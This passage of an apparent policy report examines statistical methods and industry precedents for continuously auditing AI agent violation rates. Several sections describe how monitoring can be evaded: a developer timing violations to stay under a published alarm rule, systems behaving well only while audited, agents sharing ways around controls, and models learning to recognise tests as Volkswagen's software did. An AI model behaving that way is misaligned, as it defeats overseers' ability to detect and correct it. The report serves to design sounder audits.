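| 300,000 | 9 | 49 | 3 | 0.07 |
| 400,000 | 12 | 178 | 4 | 0.03 |

The auditor raises an alarm when *M* reaches 100. If the system is exactly at its limit, *M* behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, rising and falling while its expected value stays at 1. The gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 100, no matter how long the game lasts. The chance of a false alarm is therefore also at most 1%, even if the auditor checks after every action for years.

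At the higher rate, the natural logarithm of *M* grows on average by *p*₁ × ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) − (*p*₁ − *p*₀), or about 0.000013 per action. It has to reach ln(100), or about 4.6. Dividing this threshold by the growth per action gives an estimated detection time of about 355,000 reviewed actions, which would contain about 11 violations. The true average is closer to 390,000, because the last violation usually takes *M* past 100 rather than exactly to it.

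The choice of *p*₁ matters more than that correction. If the true rate is only twice the limit, the same test takes about 2.3 million actions. If the true rate is below about 1.8 times the limit, *M* tends to fall and the alarm may never come. An auditor can guard against this by calculating *M* for five values of *p*₁ and averaging the results. The average is still a fair game, so the 1% bound holds. Detecting a tripled rate then takes at most about 35% more evidence.

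For the coding fleet, the auditor would set *p*₀ at five per 100,000 and might set *p*₁ at seven. If the auditor reviewed every call, detection would take about 1.3 million calls, or a little over half a week.

Statisticians call evidence that stays valid under constant checking an e-process. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) use e-processes for audits in which the auditor picks each new test case based on earlier results. Their method sometimes reached a conclusion after 20 observations, because an auditor who searches for weak spots finds failures far more often than one who samples at random. They warn that passing such an audit certifies a system as robust only if the auditor's search would have found a failure if one existed.

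### Starting the count again

A long period of good behaviour makes Wald's test slow to detect a change. After a million reviewed actions at the limit, with ten violations, *M* is about 0.0001. If the violation rate then triples, the auditor must review about 700,000 more actions just to bring *M* back to 1.

The British statistician E. S. Page published a remedy in 1954, the cumulative sum chart. The auditor tracks the logarithm of *M* as before but resets it to zero whenever it would fall below zero. A change on day 300 then takes no longer to detect than a change on day 1.

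The drawback is that every reset creates another opportunity for a false alarm, so a chart that runs long enough will eventually raise one. With the alarm set at 100, false alarms in the worked example would occur about once in 15 million reviewed actions. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) offers users the same choice between capping the probability of any false alarm and setting a minimum average time before one. A cap on the probability suits an alarm that would shut a system down or end its certificate, while Page's chart suits one that only starts an inquiry, where an occasional mistake does little harm and speed matters more.

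### Sampling rates and delay

If reviewers read a random 1% of actions, the 355,000 reviews in the worked example would cover a period with 35.5 million actions. A deployment that logs ten million actions a day would reach that number in under four days. By then about 1,065 violations would have happened, and reviewers would have seen 11 of them. For the coding fleet, a 1% sample would increase the time needed from half a week to about a year, because the fleet is smaller and seven is close to five.

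Sampling spreads the reviews over more activity but doesn't reduce the number needed to detect a breach. One person reviewing 150 actions a day would need about 2,400 working days to complete 355,000 reviews.

An auditor can shorten the delay by varying the sampling rate. Suppose reviewers read 1% of actions until they find a violation, and then read every action until *M* either falls back to 1 or reaches 100. They would detect a tripled violation rate after about five million actions instead of 35.5 million. If the system stayed at its limit, their total work would slightly more than double.

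There is a limit to how quickly such rules can detect a breach. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) studies monitors that review a share *b* of cases and choose which ones based only on their past reviews. In the worst case, such a monitor has to wait about 1/*b* cases for its next review, in addition to the time it needs to collect evidence. If *b* is 1%, a change just after one review can go unseen for 99 cases. This extra delay hardly matters for violations as rare as 1 in 100,000, but it can matter for common errors that a few dozen reviews would expose.

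Cao found that a monitor can avoid the wait by watching a system's inputs, which it can observe without a review, and reviewing intensively when they change. But a harmless change in inputs made the monitor request almost every review. An auditor with a fixed budget would need a separate cap on reviews, and someone would have to decide what happens when the reviews run out.

### Methods built for deployed models

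The formula for *M* assumes a known limit and yes-or-no outcomes. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a more general monitor for models whose performance may decline after release. They first measure a model's error rate on labelled data and calculate a cautious upper bound for it. During use, they keep a cautious lower bound on the live error rate that remains valid however often anyone checks it. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance.

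Podkopaev and Ramdas tested an image classifier on distorted pictures of handwritten digits. With a tolerance of ten percentage points, the alarm went off consistently only when the digit's position was shifted, which people would find among the least troublesome distortions. When fog was added to photographs, only the heaviest of three levels consistently set off the alarm. As its designers intended, the monitor did not raise an alarm for changes that did little damage, but it needs true labels for at least some live cases.

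*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) measures how surprising each new case is compared with past cases whose outcomes are known. If nothing has changed, the new cases should be spread evenly in rank among the old ones. The monitor bets against this, and its winnings serve as *M*. A second monitor tracks only the inputs. When the inputs change, the method gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones, so a mild change doesn't trigger an alarm. If the main alarm sounds while the inputs look normal, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

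They compared their method with the earlier one on three datasets, with 200 runs each. The figures are the average number of cases between a harmful change and the alarm.

| Dataset | Prinster and colleagues, 1% chance of any false alarm | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same guarantee | Prinster and colleagues, 20,000 cases between false alarms | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
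| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The newer method was more than three times as fast under the stricter guarantee. Under the weaker guarantee its advantage was much smaller, and on the bicycle-hire data it was no faster. Prinster and colleagues later corrected a theorem that had omitted an assumption, and say their experiments are unaffected. Both methods needed only hundreds of cases because failures are common in these datasets. Neither result suggests that an auditor could check a limit of 1 in 100,000 with so few cases.

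Later methods try to use fewer human labels. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) have a machine label most cases and people label a few. They use the difference between human and machine labels on those few cases to correct the machine's overall estimate. This removes the machine's bias no matter how poor its labels are, and the method detected harmful changes sooner than existing methods in tests on images, a language model and telecommunications. The correction helps less when violations are rare. If 1 in 100,000 actions is a violation, a sample of 1,000 human-reviewed actions would usually contain none, so auditors would learn almost nothing from it about how many violations the machine misses.

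Sequential tests can also follow a single task. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) uses the scores that a checking model gives an agent after each step. It calculates how many times more probable the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one (*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, 2026). If the developer accepts a 5% chance of stopping a good run, the alarm sounds when that ratio reaches 20. A developer could use such a test to halt one agent and Page's chart to track the whole fleet.

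### Detectors that miss violations or change

Most auditors would use classifiers to find likely violations, and would adjust *p*₀ and *p*₁ for the share the classifiers catch. The two-stage system described earlier catches 72%, so the limit of 1 in 100,000 becomes 0.72 confirmed violations per 100,000 actions. Because the system covers every action, auditors would detect a tripled rate after about 494,000 actions. In a deployment with ten million actions a day, that would take little more than an hour, compared with several days using a 1% random sample.

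That speed depends on a stable catch rate. If the share of violations caught fell from 72% to 24% while the violation rate tripled, the confirmed rate would not change, so the auditor also has to monitor the catch rate and set a separate alarm for it.

When the detector is an AI judge, Li proposes a way to tell whether a shift in scores comes from the judge itself. People label a fixed set of examples before monitoring begins, and the judge rescores some of them at regular intervals. Because the examples and human labels stay the same, any shift in these scores must come from the judge. When Li silently replaced the judge with another version, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When a stricter scoring prompt distorted the main monitor, the method identified the cause correctly in 110 of 120 runs. It can detect only changes that affect the chosen examples, so an auditor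 should add new kinds of violation to the set as reviewers discover them.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) addresses the case where the judge makes errors but does not change over time. It tests whether a model's rate of unsafe responses exceeds a threshold by combining a large set of judge labels with a smaller set that also has correct labels. This is again difficult when violations are rare, because the smaller set must contain enough of them to measure how many the judge misses.

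### Agents that act together

The 1% bound requires that the chance of a violation never exceeds *p*₀, whatever happened before. Agents that share instructions, copy each other or exchange messages, as OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face attack, can break this condition. After one agent finds a way around a control, several more may use it within minutes.

If violations in the worked example come in bursts of five while the average rate stays exactly at the limit, the chance of ever raising a false alarm rises from less than 1% to about 29%. One burst multiplies *M* by 243, so a burst early in the count is enough to raise an alarm.

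Bursts would also cast doubt on the coding fleet's breach, which looked certain. If the violations came 25 at a time, week six had seven bursts, while a fleet at the limit would average five. Chance alone would produce seven or more in about 24% of weeks.

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, counts whole episodes because correlated actions don't supply additional independent trials. An auditor could treat all violations with a common cause as one event if the grouping rule is set before anyone sees the data. Otherwise the developer could merge separate failures into one. Counting episodes makes detection slower and hides how large each episode was, because one agent opening one file counts the same as hundreds of agents attacking a company. The auditor would also need a limit on the size of each episode.

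### Changes in use

Suppose 95% of the coding fleet's calls are for routine maintenance, with four violations per 100,000 calls, and 5% are for security work, with 20 per 100,000. The overall rate is 4.8, just within the limit. If security work grows to 20% of calls, the rate rises to 7.2 even though the agents behave as before on each type of task.

This is still a breach, but returning to the old model version would not help. To find the cause, the auditor needs separate rates for each type of work.

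Separate rates also reveal problems that an average hides. In one of Li's experiments, quality declined mildly in a single topic. Monitors for individual topics detected the decline, but a monitor for all topics combined did not at any of the three sampling rates tested. However, running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. Twenty independent tests, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, have about an 18% chance of producing at least one. Raising each test's alarm threshold from 100 to 2,000 brings the overall chance back to 1%, but each test then needs about 65% more evidence.

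Measuring changes in inputs is a poor substitute for counting failures. Cao trained a model to predict income from Californian census data and applied it elsewhere. The inputs from Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, yet the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. Methods that adapt to new inputs, such as WATCH, suit a developer who wants to know whether a model still works as expected. They are less suited to enforcing an absolute limit on violations, which should not loosen because users have moved to riskier tasks.

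### A developer who knows the alarm rule

Publishing the alarm rule lets others check the auditor's work, but it also shows a developer how to exceed the limit without triggering an alarm. Under Wald's test, a million clean actions would lower *M* so far that the developer could follow them with 22 violations in quick succession without an alarm. Page's chart would raise an alarm at the fifth violation. A developer could also hold the rate at 1.7 times the limit, which a test designed for a tripled rate would probably never detect. Averaging over several values of *p*₁ lets the test detect most of the excess rates it would otherwise miss.

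A greater danger is a system that behaves well until the checking ends. Singh studied an attacker who waits until an AI system has passed its assessment before tampering with it. In a simulation of cooperating robots, the attacker brought the robots' planned positions too close together in 34 of 36 episodes after certification. In a simulated banking task, the attacker caused about two additional security violations for every four tasks. No change to the statistical test could have prevented this, because the records before certification were identical to those of a system that had not been tampered with. A developer that tightened its filters only during an audit would create the same problem.

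Continued monitoring reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them. Singh let an attacker see both the alarm rule and the current evidence, and allowed the monitor to revoke permission permanently. Violations fell from 12 to 3.81 per 24 tasks, partly because the system completed fewer tasks after losing permission. An auditor can publish the rule and still make evasion harder by keeping the sampled actions and the current value of *M* private. The evidence should also carry over between model versions, because otherwise a developer could erase a bad record by releasing an update.

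### Why counting cannot certify very rare catastrophes

Suppose a developer claims that its agents cause a catastrophe less than once in a billion actions. By the rule of three, the auditor would need to observe three billion actions without a catastrophe to support that claim. The coding fleet would take 23 years to produce that many, and the count applies only while the system stays the same. If the developer changes the model every six weeks, each version takes at most 15 million actions, which can support a limit no lower than 1 in 5 million.

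Real tests fall short by similar margins. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a search for new types of failure in about 700,000 samples. Under its rules, finding no new type frequent enough to count would rule out only types more common than about 1 in 35,000, and only if the search missed none of them. Kaur calculates that a clean result from 100,000 trials is nearly uninformative about harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, because it less than doubles the odds that a model's rate is half a given rate rather than the full rate.

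Sequential tests have a worse problem here, because *M* rises only when violations happen. In the worked example, *M* cannot reach 100 before the fifth violation. The limit for a catastrophe therefore has to be zero.

Some researchers try to estimate rare failures by first making them common. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs of a model typically contain no failure, which is not enough to determine the failure rate. Its method pushes a model in the opposite direction from its latest training until failures are frequent, measures how often they occur, and uses the result to estimate the original model's failure rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead measures how likely each test query is to produce a bad response and projects the risk for a much larger number of queries. Its forecasts assume that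 the test queries resemble future ones and that the most dangerous queries follow a predictable pattern.

These estimates are useful for comparing two versions of a model. They are weaker grounds for certifying one, since *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that earlier methods for estimating rare harmful outputs do not guarantee accuracy. Kaur recommends tests that separate dangerous models from safe ones more sharply. One trial of a test that produces harm from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But someone would first have to establish those percentages, and for catastrophic behaviour there may be no known dangerous models to test.

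### What precursor events can add

A precursor is a more frequent and less harmful event that tends to come before a catastrophe, such as an agent's attempt, blocked by the gateway, to reach a forbidden address. If every route to the catastrophe includes such an attempt, the catastrophe's rate equals the rate of attempts multiplied by the share that get through. A limit of one catastrophe in a billion actions could then be split into a limit of one attempt in 100,000 actions and a limit of one success in 10,000 attempts.

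An auditor can support the first part with about 300,000 clean actions and the second with 30,000 planted attempts, all blocked. That takes 330,000 checks instead of three billion. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so the auditor can be at least 90% confident that both hold.

The result of the multiplication is only as reliable as its assumptions. An agent might find a method that nobody thought to plant. A single cause might also both produce an attempt and disable the barrier, as when an agent steals the gateway's administrator password. If the barrier fails in one real attempt in 1,000 for that reason, the catastrophe rate is ten times the limit, even though every planted attempt was blocked. The calculation also omits any catastrophe that needs no network connection.

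Precursors are therefore more useful for raising alarms than for certifying safety. A rise in blocked attempts gives an auditor grounds to investigate before anyone is harmed, and it can become clear within days. A fall is harder to interpret, because the agents may have improved, the monitors may have weakened, or the developer may have trained the model to avoid the one behaviour that the auditor counts. To test for this last possibility, the auditor has to look for precursors that the developer doesn't know are being counted.

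## Industries that monitor continuously with instruments

Every test for a breach depends on accurate readings. Monitors break, drift out of calibration, and sometimes read low because their owners want them to. Other industries have dealt with these problems for years, with mixed success.

### Power-plant chimneys

Under a federal rule known as Part 75, operators of large US power plants buy and run their own continuous emissions monitoring systems. These instruments sample the gas in a chimney and produce a figure for every hour the plant burns fuel. J. J. Keller's *Part 75 Continuous Emission Monitoring*, a reprint of the rule, lists sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, carbon dioxide, gas flow and the opacity of the smoke among the things to measure. The sulphur dioxide limit is a yearly total. The operator must hold a tradable permit for every ton the plant emits, and pays a penalty for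 each ton it cannot cover.

Because operators own the instruments, the rule also sets out how to check them. Each day the monitor measures gas of a known concentration from a cylinder. If its reading is wrong by more than 5% of its measuring range, its data are not valid until it passes the check again. Each quarter technicians repeat this check with gas at three concentrations. Twice a year a testing team, usually from an outside firm, takes at least nine measurements in the chimney with its own equipment and compares them with the monitor's. A monitor whose readings closely match the team's needs this test only once a year.

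The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) also requires operators to correct for a monitor that reads too low. If the testers measure 210 parts per million on average, the monitor shows 200, and the difference is too consistent to be chance, the operator has to multiply later readings by 1.05. The rule makes no downward adjustment for a monitor that reads too high. An AI auditor could likewise require the coding fleet's developer to scale up its counts of violations until its monitors miss fewer of them.

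Gaps in the data also count against the operator. eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures*, the text in force in July 2026, sets the value the operator must record for an hour without a valid sulphur dioxide reading. That value depends on availability, which is normally the share of the last 8,760 operating hours with valid data. The right-hand column shows an invented plant that usually emits 200 parts per million (ppm) and has lost 30 hours of data.

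| Availability | Short gap | Longer gap | Value for each of the 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours just before and after | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or that average if higher | 260 ppm |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: the same average | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or that average if higher | 290 ppm |
| 80% to 90% | Highest of the last 720 valid hours | The same | 400 ppm |
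| Below 80% | Highest concentration the plant could produce | The same | 900 ppm |

An operator that neglects its monitor could therefore need 4.5 times as many permits for the missing hours. It can avoid this by installing a certified backup.

The rule is lenient about short gaps. An operator with 95% availability can lose 438 hours of data a year, and if no gap lasts longer than a day, all of them are filled using data from the neighbouring hours. Someone could fraudulently switch the monitor off before a day of high emissions, but even doubling emissions in all 438 hours would hide less than 5% of the yearly total. An AI developer can't be as lenient, because the coding fleet makes about 360,000 calls in 24 hours and one of them could delete a customer's data.

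High substitute values also require a known worst case. Engineers can calculate the most a chimney could emit from the sulphur content of its fuel. For an agent, every call could in principle be unauthorised. Assuming that they all were, one unlogged hour would add nearly 15,000 violations to the coding fleet's record, more than 100 times its weekly limit of 125. A power plant has to keep running when its monitor fails because people need the electricity. Most AI agents can pause, so stopping them when their logging stops would be simpler and safer than assuming a number of violations.

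### The Surat trial

Monitors may record emissions without reducing them. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2020) tested whether they reduce emissions in Surat, an industrial city in the Indian state of Gujarat, working with the state's pollution regulator. *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India* compared 141 randomly chosen plants that had to install monitors early with 139 that could wait.

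The plants bought the monitors, which measured the soot and dust leaving the chimney and sent the regulator minute-by-minute data. At first the plants also paid the vendors who calibrated the monitors. In 2017 the regulator noticed that the monitors gave lower readings than its earlier manual inspections. Independent testers repeated the calibration and found that true emissions were much higher.

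Each week the regulator picked the five plants with the worst emissions and the five that had sent the least data. A plant received a text message and an email in the first week, a letter in the second, and a request for a meeting in the third. After a fourth week, inspectors visited and took their own sample. Only that sample could lead to a penalty, because the regulations did not allow penalties based on the monitors' readings.

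The researchers found no difference in pollution between the groups. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because 40% of the late group had also installed monitors, although none of those plants was sending data to the regulator. The trial's designers also did not expect to reliably detect a fall smaller than about 20%.

The regulator then tested a market in which plants needed a permit for each kilogram of emissions their monitors recorded. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries*, randomly assigned 162 plants to the market and left 156 under the old inspections, with monitors required at all of them. The trial covered ten periods of four to six weeks between September 2019 and April 2021, with a break for a Covid-19 lockdown. The regulator gave out 80% of the permits free and auctioned the rest, and plants could trade them.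 A plant paid twice the maximum permit price for every kilogram its permits did not cover, out of a deposit it had made in advance.

The regulator enforced this from the start. In the first period one plant emitted 3,260 kg more than its permits allowed and had not made its deposit. The regulator closed it for two weeks and collected 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the missing permits would have cost.

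Market plants held enough permits 99% of the time, whereas only 66% had met the old standard before the trial. They emitted 20% to 30% less than plants outside the market, and the researchers estimate that reaching a given level of emissions cost 11% less. Both groups had to install monitors, so the instruments alone can't explain the difference. But the market's overall cap also turned out stricter than the old rules, and the trial does not separate the effect of the stricter cap from that of automatic fines. The researchers had helped design the market and sat on the committee that oversaw it.

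Plants in the market lost money when their data were missing, because the regulator assumed higher emissions the more data a plant lost. These plants reported more reliably than the others throughout the trial. After the lockdown, however, the rule assigned high emissions to plants that had not yet reopened. Without extra permits from the regulator, 37 plants would have failed to comply, and Greenstone and colleagues calculate that compliance would have been 97%. An auditor applying a similar rule to AI would have to distinguish an idle system from one running unrecorded, for example by checking its computing bill.

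The regulator also had to correct its own projection. Its first cap, 280 tons a month, assumed that every plant always ran at full capacity and at the highest legal concentration. Monitoring showed that this cap was too high, and the regulator lowered it in steps to 170 tons. AI developers can also set limits too high. If the coding fleet stays at two violations per 100,000 calls for months, a limit of five lets the rate more than double before anyone has to respond. An auditor could ask the developer to lower the limit once there is enough real data.

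Gujarat has since started work on a second market, in Ahmedabad, and neighbouring Maharashtra is developing one for sulphur dioxide, according to *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*.

### Flight data monitoring

Airlines look for warning signs in flights that ended safely. A recorder on the aircraft stores hundreds of measurements, such as speed, height and engine power, many of them at least once a second. After the flight, the airline copies the data, and software compares them with thresholds. One common threshold is a descent rate of 1,000 feet a minute when the aircraft is below 1,000 feet on its approach to the runway. A faster descent counts as an event even if the landing was smooth. Airlines grade events by severity and track how often each type occurs.

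International standards require this practice, called flight data monitoring, for airlines that fly aeroplanes with a take-off weight above 27 tonnes, but it is voluntary in the United States. The airline owns the recorder, chooses many of the thresholds and reads the results. Regulators oversee the programme but seldom see data that identify a crew. If a recorder fails, the airline analyses fewer flights, and nobody substitutes pessimistic values for the missing data. Flight data monitoring is therefore continuous but not independent, much like the monitoring that AI developers already do of their own agents.

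Pilots might resist the programme if any event could cost them their jobs. Airlines therefore restrict who can learn which crew was flying, often to one trusted pilot who asks the crew what happened. The US aviation regulator has also promised not to use data from approved programmes to punish airlines or their staff, except for crimes and deliberate acts.

AI agents don't need such a promise, but the engineers who supervise them might. An engineer who expects blame for misjudging an alert has a reason to write less down. Companies have a similar reason, since California's lawsuit against OpenAI refers to incidents that OpenAI itself reported to investigators. Protecting individual staff would encourage fuller records with few drawbacks. Protecting companies is harder to justify. US airlines have such protection, but regulators also inspect their aircraft, crews and training. Brundage and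 colleagues argue that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than ordinary consumer products.

Recorded data are also useless until somebody reads them. In 2014 a business jet crashed on take-off at Bedford, Massachusetts, killing all seven people on board, after its pilots left the flight controls locked. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the recorder after the crash and found that the pilots had skipped the full control check before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs.

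### From Bell Laboratories to FedRAMP

Accountants began to automate audits when company records moved onto computers. In *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (1991), Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper described software that AT&T Bell Laboratories had developed for the telephone company's internal auditors, who used it on a large billing system. The software collected figures from reports that the billing system already produced, so the auditors didn't have to alter that system. It compared the figures with preset standards and raised alarms at four levels. The first level covered faults in the audit software, which would include a missing report. Second-level alarms went to the billing system's managers, third-level alarms to the auditors, and fourth-level alarms to top management as well.

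This method suits billing because the numbers have to add up. If 100,000 accounts enter one step, 99,200 leave it with a bill and the system rejects 500, then 300 are missing, whatever the reason. The count of AI chips is the same kind of check, which would also work for agents and passwords. But the method can't find violations that reviewers overlook, because an overlooked violation is counted as a harmless action and the total still balances. The auditors who used the Bell system also worked for the company they audited.

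In information security, outside assessors supplement companies' own monitoring. FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, requires providers to scan their own systems for known weaknesses. Under its older process, providers submitted scan results every month, and an outside assessor examined each provider once a year. Providers had 30 days to fix a high-risk weakness, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 for a low one.

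Rules introduced in 2026 make the reporting more continuous. FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* encourages automated monitoring and helps agencies use current security information that a provider shares with all of them. Adoption was optional from July 2026 and is mandatory for certified services from January 2027, with a grace period until their next independent assessment. According to the consultancy Elevate, an Ongoing Certification Report and a Quarterly Review with agencies replace the yearly assessment. Outside assessors will still have a role, since FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* sets rules for all independent assessments. The provider usually hires the assessor, an arrangement that researchers tested on pollution auditors in a separate Gujarat trial.

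The programme has also become stricter about gaps in monitoring. FedRAMP's *RFC-0026 Clarifying CA-7 Continuous Monitoring Expectations for Rev5 Providers* proposed that assessors treat any failure to meet the monitoring requirement as a high-impact finding. New rules on detecting and fixing weaknesses become mandatory on 7 December 2026. Elevate reports that services will lose their certification if they don't follow these rules by the time the grace period ends on 7 March 2027.

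Each agency decides for itself whether a cloud service remains safe enough to use. FedRAMP warns agencies, "Do not expect FedRAMP or other agencies to monitor these systems for you!" It adds that government auditors commonly fault agencies for failing to monitor their cloud services properly. When a provider sends one report to many customers, each may assume that another has read it carefully. An AI developer's reports would need at least one named outside reader with a duty to respond.

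Security assessors have no physical unit to work with, but they share public catalogues that list known software flaws and score their severity from 0 to 10. Two assessors who scan the same system can therefore expect similar results. AI auditors could build a similar catalogue of known agent violations, which would make counts from different companies easier to compare but would not help with new kinds of misbehaviour.

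### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

Volkswagen deceived US regulators for years, even though the regulators' instruments were accurate and the legal limit was clear. In the official emissions test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed schedule of speeds while its steering wheel stays almost still. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected this pattern and switched the emission controls fully on. In normal driving it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

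Researchers uncovered Volkswagen's emissions fraud by accident while studying how cleanly diesel cars ran in everyday use. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned the study from West Virginia University. In 2013 the university's engineers fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them on public roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted about 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat about 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, which suggested that the equipment worked and that a diesel car could comply. Both Volkswagens passed the standard test in a laboratory run by California's air regulator.

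After the results appeared in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that the problem remained. It also altered the laboratory test by repeating one part of the schedule, and emissions rose as the test went on. In September 2015, 16 months after the university's report, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to cheat emissions tests, after state and federal regulators refused to approve the next year's models.

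Volkswagen's laboratory emissions readings were correct, so better calibration would not have exposed its deception. The deception came to light when engineers whom the company had neither chosen nor paid compared the same cars' emissions in the laboratory and on the road. They did not need Volkswagen's permission, since anyone can rent or borrow a car. But their measurements did not show why the results differed, and Volkswagen explained the difference only when regulators threatened its sales.

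An AI auditor can make the same comparison between scheduled probes and logs of real work. If the coding fleet commits one violation per 100,000 calls in probes and seven in real work, the auditor should investigate, even though the real work may be harder. From September 2017, the European Union capped new car models' nitrogen oxide emissions on the road at 2.1 times the laboratory limit. A developer could commit to a similar cap on the ratio of its agents' violation rate in real work to their rate in probes.

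Access is the main difficulty, because outsiders can't rent a system that a company uses only internally. The cause may also be harder to prove. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise tests, but a model may learn to do this without anyone intending it, so an auditor who searched the developer's code and emails might find no evidence.

### What carries over to AI

A ton of sulphur dioxide is the same whichever chimney it comes from, so regulators can add up emissions, let companies trade permits and set a fine per ton. Laboratories can also fill a cylinder with a known concentration of the gas and trace that concentration back to a national standard, so that everyone's monitors give consistent readings.

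Harmful behaviour has neither an agreed unit nor a physical reference standard. A count of violations treats opening a password file the same as deleting a customer's database. Planted violations are only a rough substitute for the calibration gas used to check emissions monitors. Resource limits are much closer to emissions limits, because chips, dollars and running hours have agreed units.

| Feature | Does it carry over to AI? | What an auditor would have to change |
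|---|---|---|
| A total in an agreed unit (emissions) | For resource limits only | Set separate safety limits for minor and severe violations instead of adding them up |
| Daily calibration against a known standard (emissions) | In part | Plant violations, and replace them often so that developers can't tune their monitors to them |
| Accuracy tests with separate equipment (emissions) | Yes | Use reviewers and log copies that the developer does not control |
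| Upward correction for a monitor that reads low (emissions) | Yes, if the auditor can measure the catch rate | Measure it separately for each type of violation |
| High substitute values for missing data (emissions, Surat) | In part | Pause the agents; use substitute values only where a pause would do harm |
| Automatic fines for each unit over the limit (Surat) | For resource limits; risky for safety limits | Fix the definition of a violation first, because fines reward a narrow one |
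| Thresholds for events that precede accidents (airlines) | Yes | Count blocked attempts as well as completed violations |
| Confidentiality for staff (airlines) | Yes | Protect the names of staff but let the auditor publish findings about the company |
| Totals that must balance (Bell Laboratories) | For chips, agents and credentials | Review samples of actions separately to find missed violations |
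| One report shared by all customers (FedRAMP) | Yes | Name an outside reader who has to respond |
| Comparison of tests with normal use (Volkswagen) | Yes, with the developer's consent or a legal right of access | Secure access to live logs before the system starts running |

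## Industries that keep inspectors on site

Instruments record only what somebody decided to measure, so nuclear regulators and bank supervisors also station inspectors inside the firms they oversee. The inspectors can watch work in progress, read internal papers and question staff. They have caught many problems early, but they have also missed serious ones or reacted too late.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

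The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tried out resident inspectors in 1974 and launched the full programme in 1978, a year before the accident at Three Mile Island. Each US nuclear plant has at least two. In December 2022 the NRC counted about 150 resident inspectors, including some at fuel factories and construction sites.

A resident inspector starts the day in the control room, asks the operators about the state of the plant, and then attends the managers' planning meeting. Later, the inspector might read logbooks, watch a pump test, check that the company has fixed a fault it recorded, or listen to an employee's safety concern. Some inspections are at night or on weekends. At fuel factories, NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) calls for at least 50 hours of these a year, on days that staff can't predict.

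Federal rules, as reproduced by FindLaw, require the operator to give inspectors a private, rent-free office and "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to that of regular employees, subject to the usual identity, security and radiation checks. Employees at a power reactor may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. An AI company could break a similar rule by accident, for example if its software notified a team whenever an evaluator opened the team's logs.

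Resident inspectors are federal employees, but most of their funding comes from the industry. The law requires the NRC to recover its budget, as far as practicable, through fees from the firms it regulates. Operators can't choose their inspector or withhold the fee because they dislike a finding. But they save money when the NRC inspects less, because it bills each plant for the hours inspectors work there.

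### Colour bands and set responses

Since 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Oversight Process has combined inspectors' findings with figures from plant operators. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper from the agency's executive director for operations, says the previous system had a reputation for being inconsistent and highly subjective. The newer process covers seven "cornerstones", including preventing events that could start an accident, maintaining the barriers that hold in radioactive material, and protecting against sabotage.

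Operators calculate performance indicators for these areas and report them every quarter. One indicator is the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, counted over the last four quarters. A score of up to three is green, above three is white, above six is yellow and above 25 is red. A reactor with four such shutdowns in 8,000 hours scores 3.5, which is white.

Inspectors' findings receive the same colours. For most findings about reactor safety, the colour depends on how much the fault raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million is green, and an increase of more than one in 10,000 is red. The Action Matrix then combines both kinds of result, in simplified form like this:

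| Results | NRC's response |
|---|---|
| All green | Baseline inspections, which every plant receives |
| One or two white results in a cornerstone | An extra inspection of the causes and the repairs |
| Three white results or one yellow in a cornerstone | A broader extra inspection that also looks for related problems |
| One red result, several yellow ones, or lasting problems in one or more cornerstones | A large team inspects the plant, and the NRC may order changes |
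| Performance that the NRC judges unacceptable | The plant may not operate |

An AI developer could adopt similar bands. Up to five unauthorised actions per 100,000 calls might count as green for a fleet of coding agents. An outsider would review the cause if the rate rose above five, the agents would lose permission to change files above ten, and the fleet would stop above 25. Managers would then not have to decide whether a bad result was bad enough to act on.

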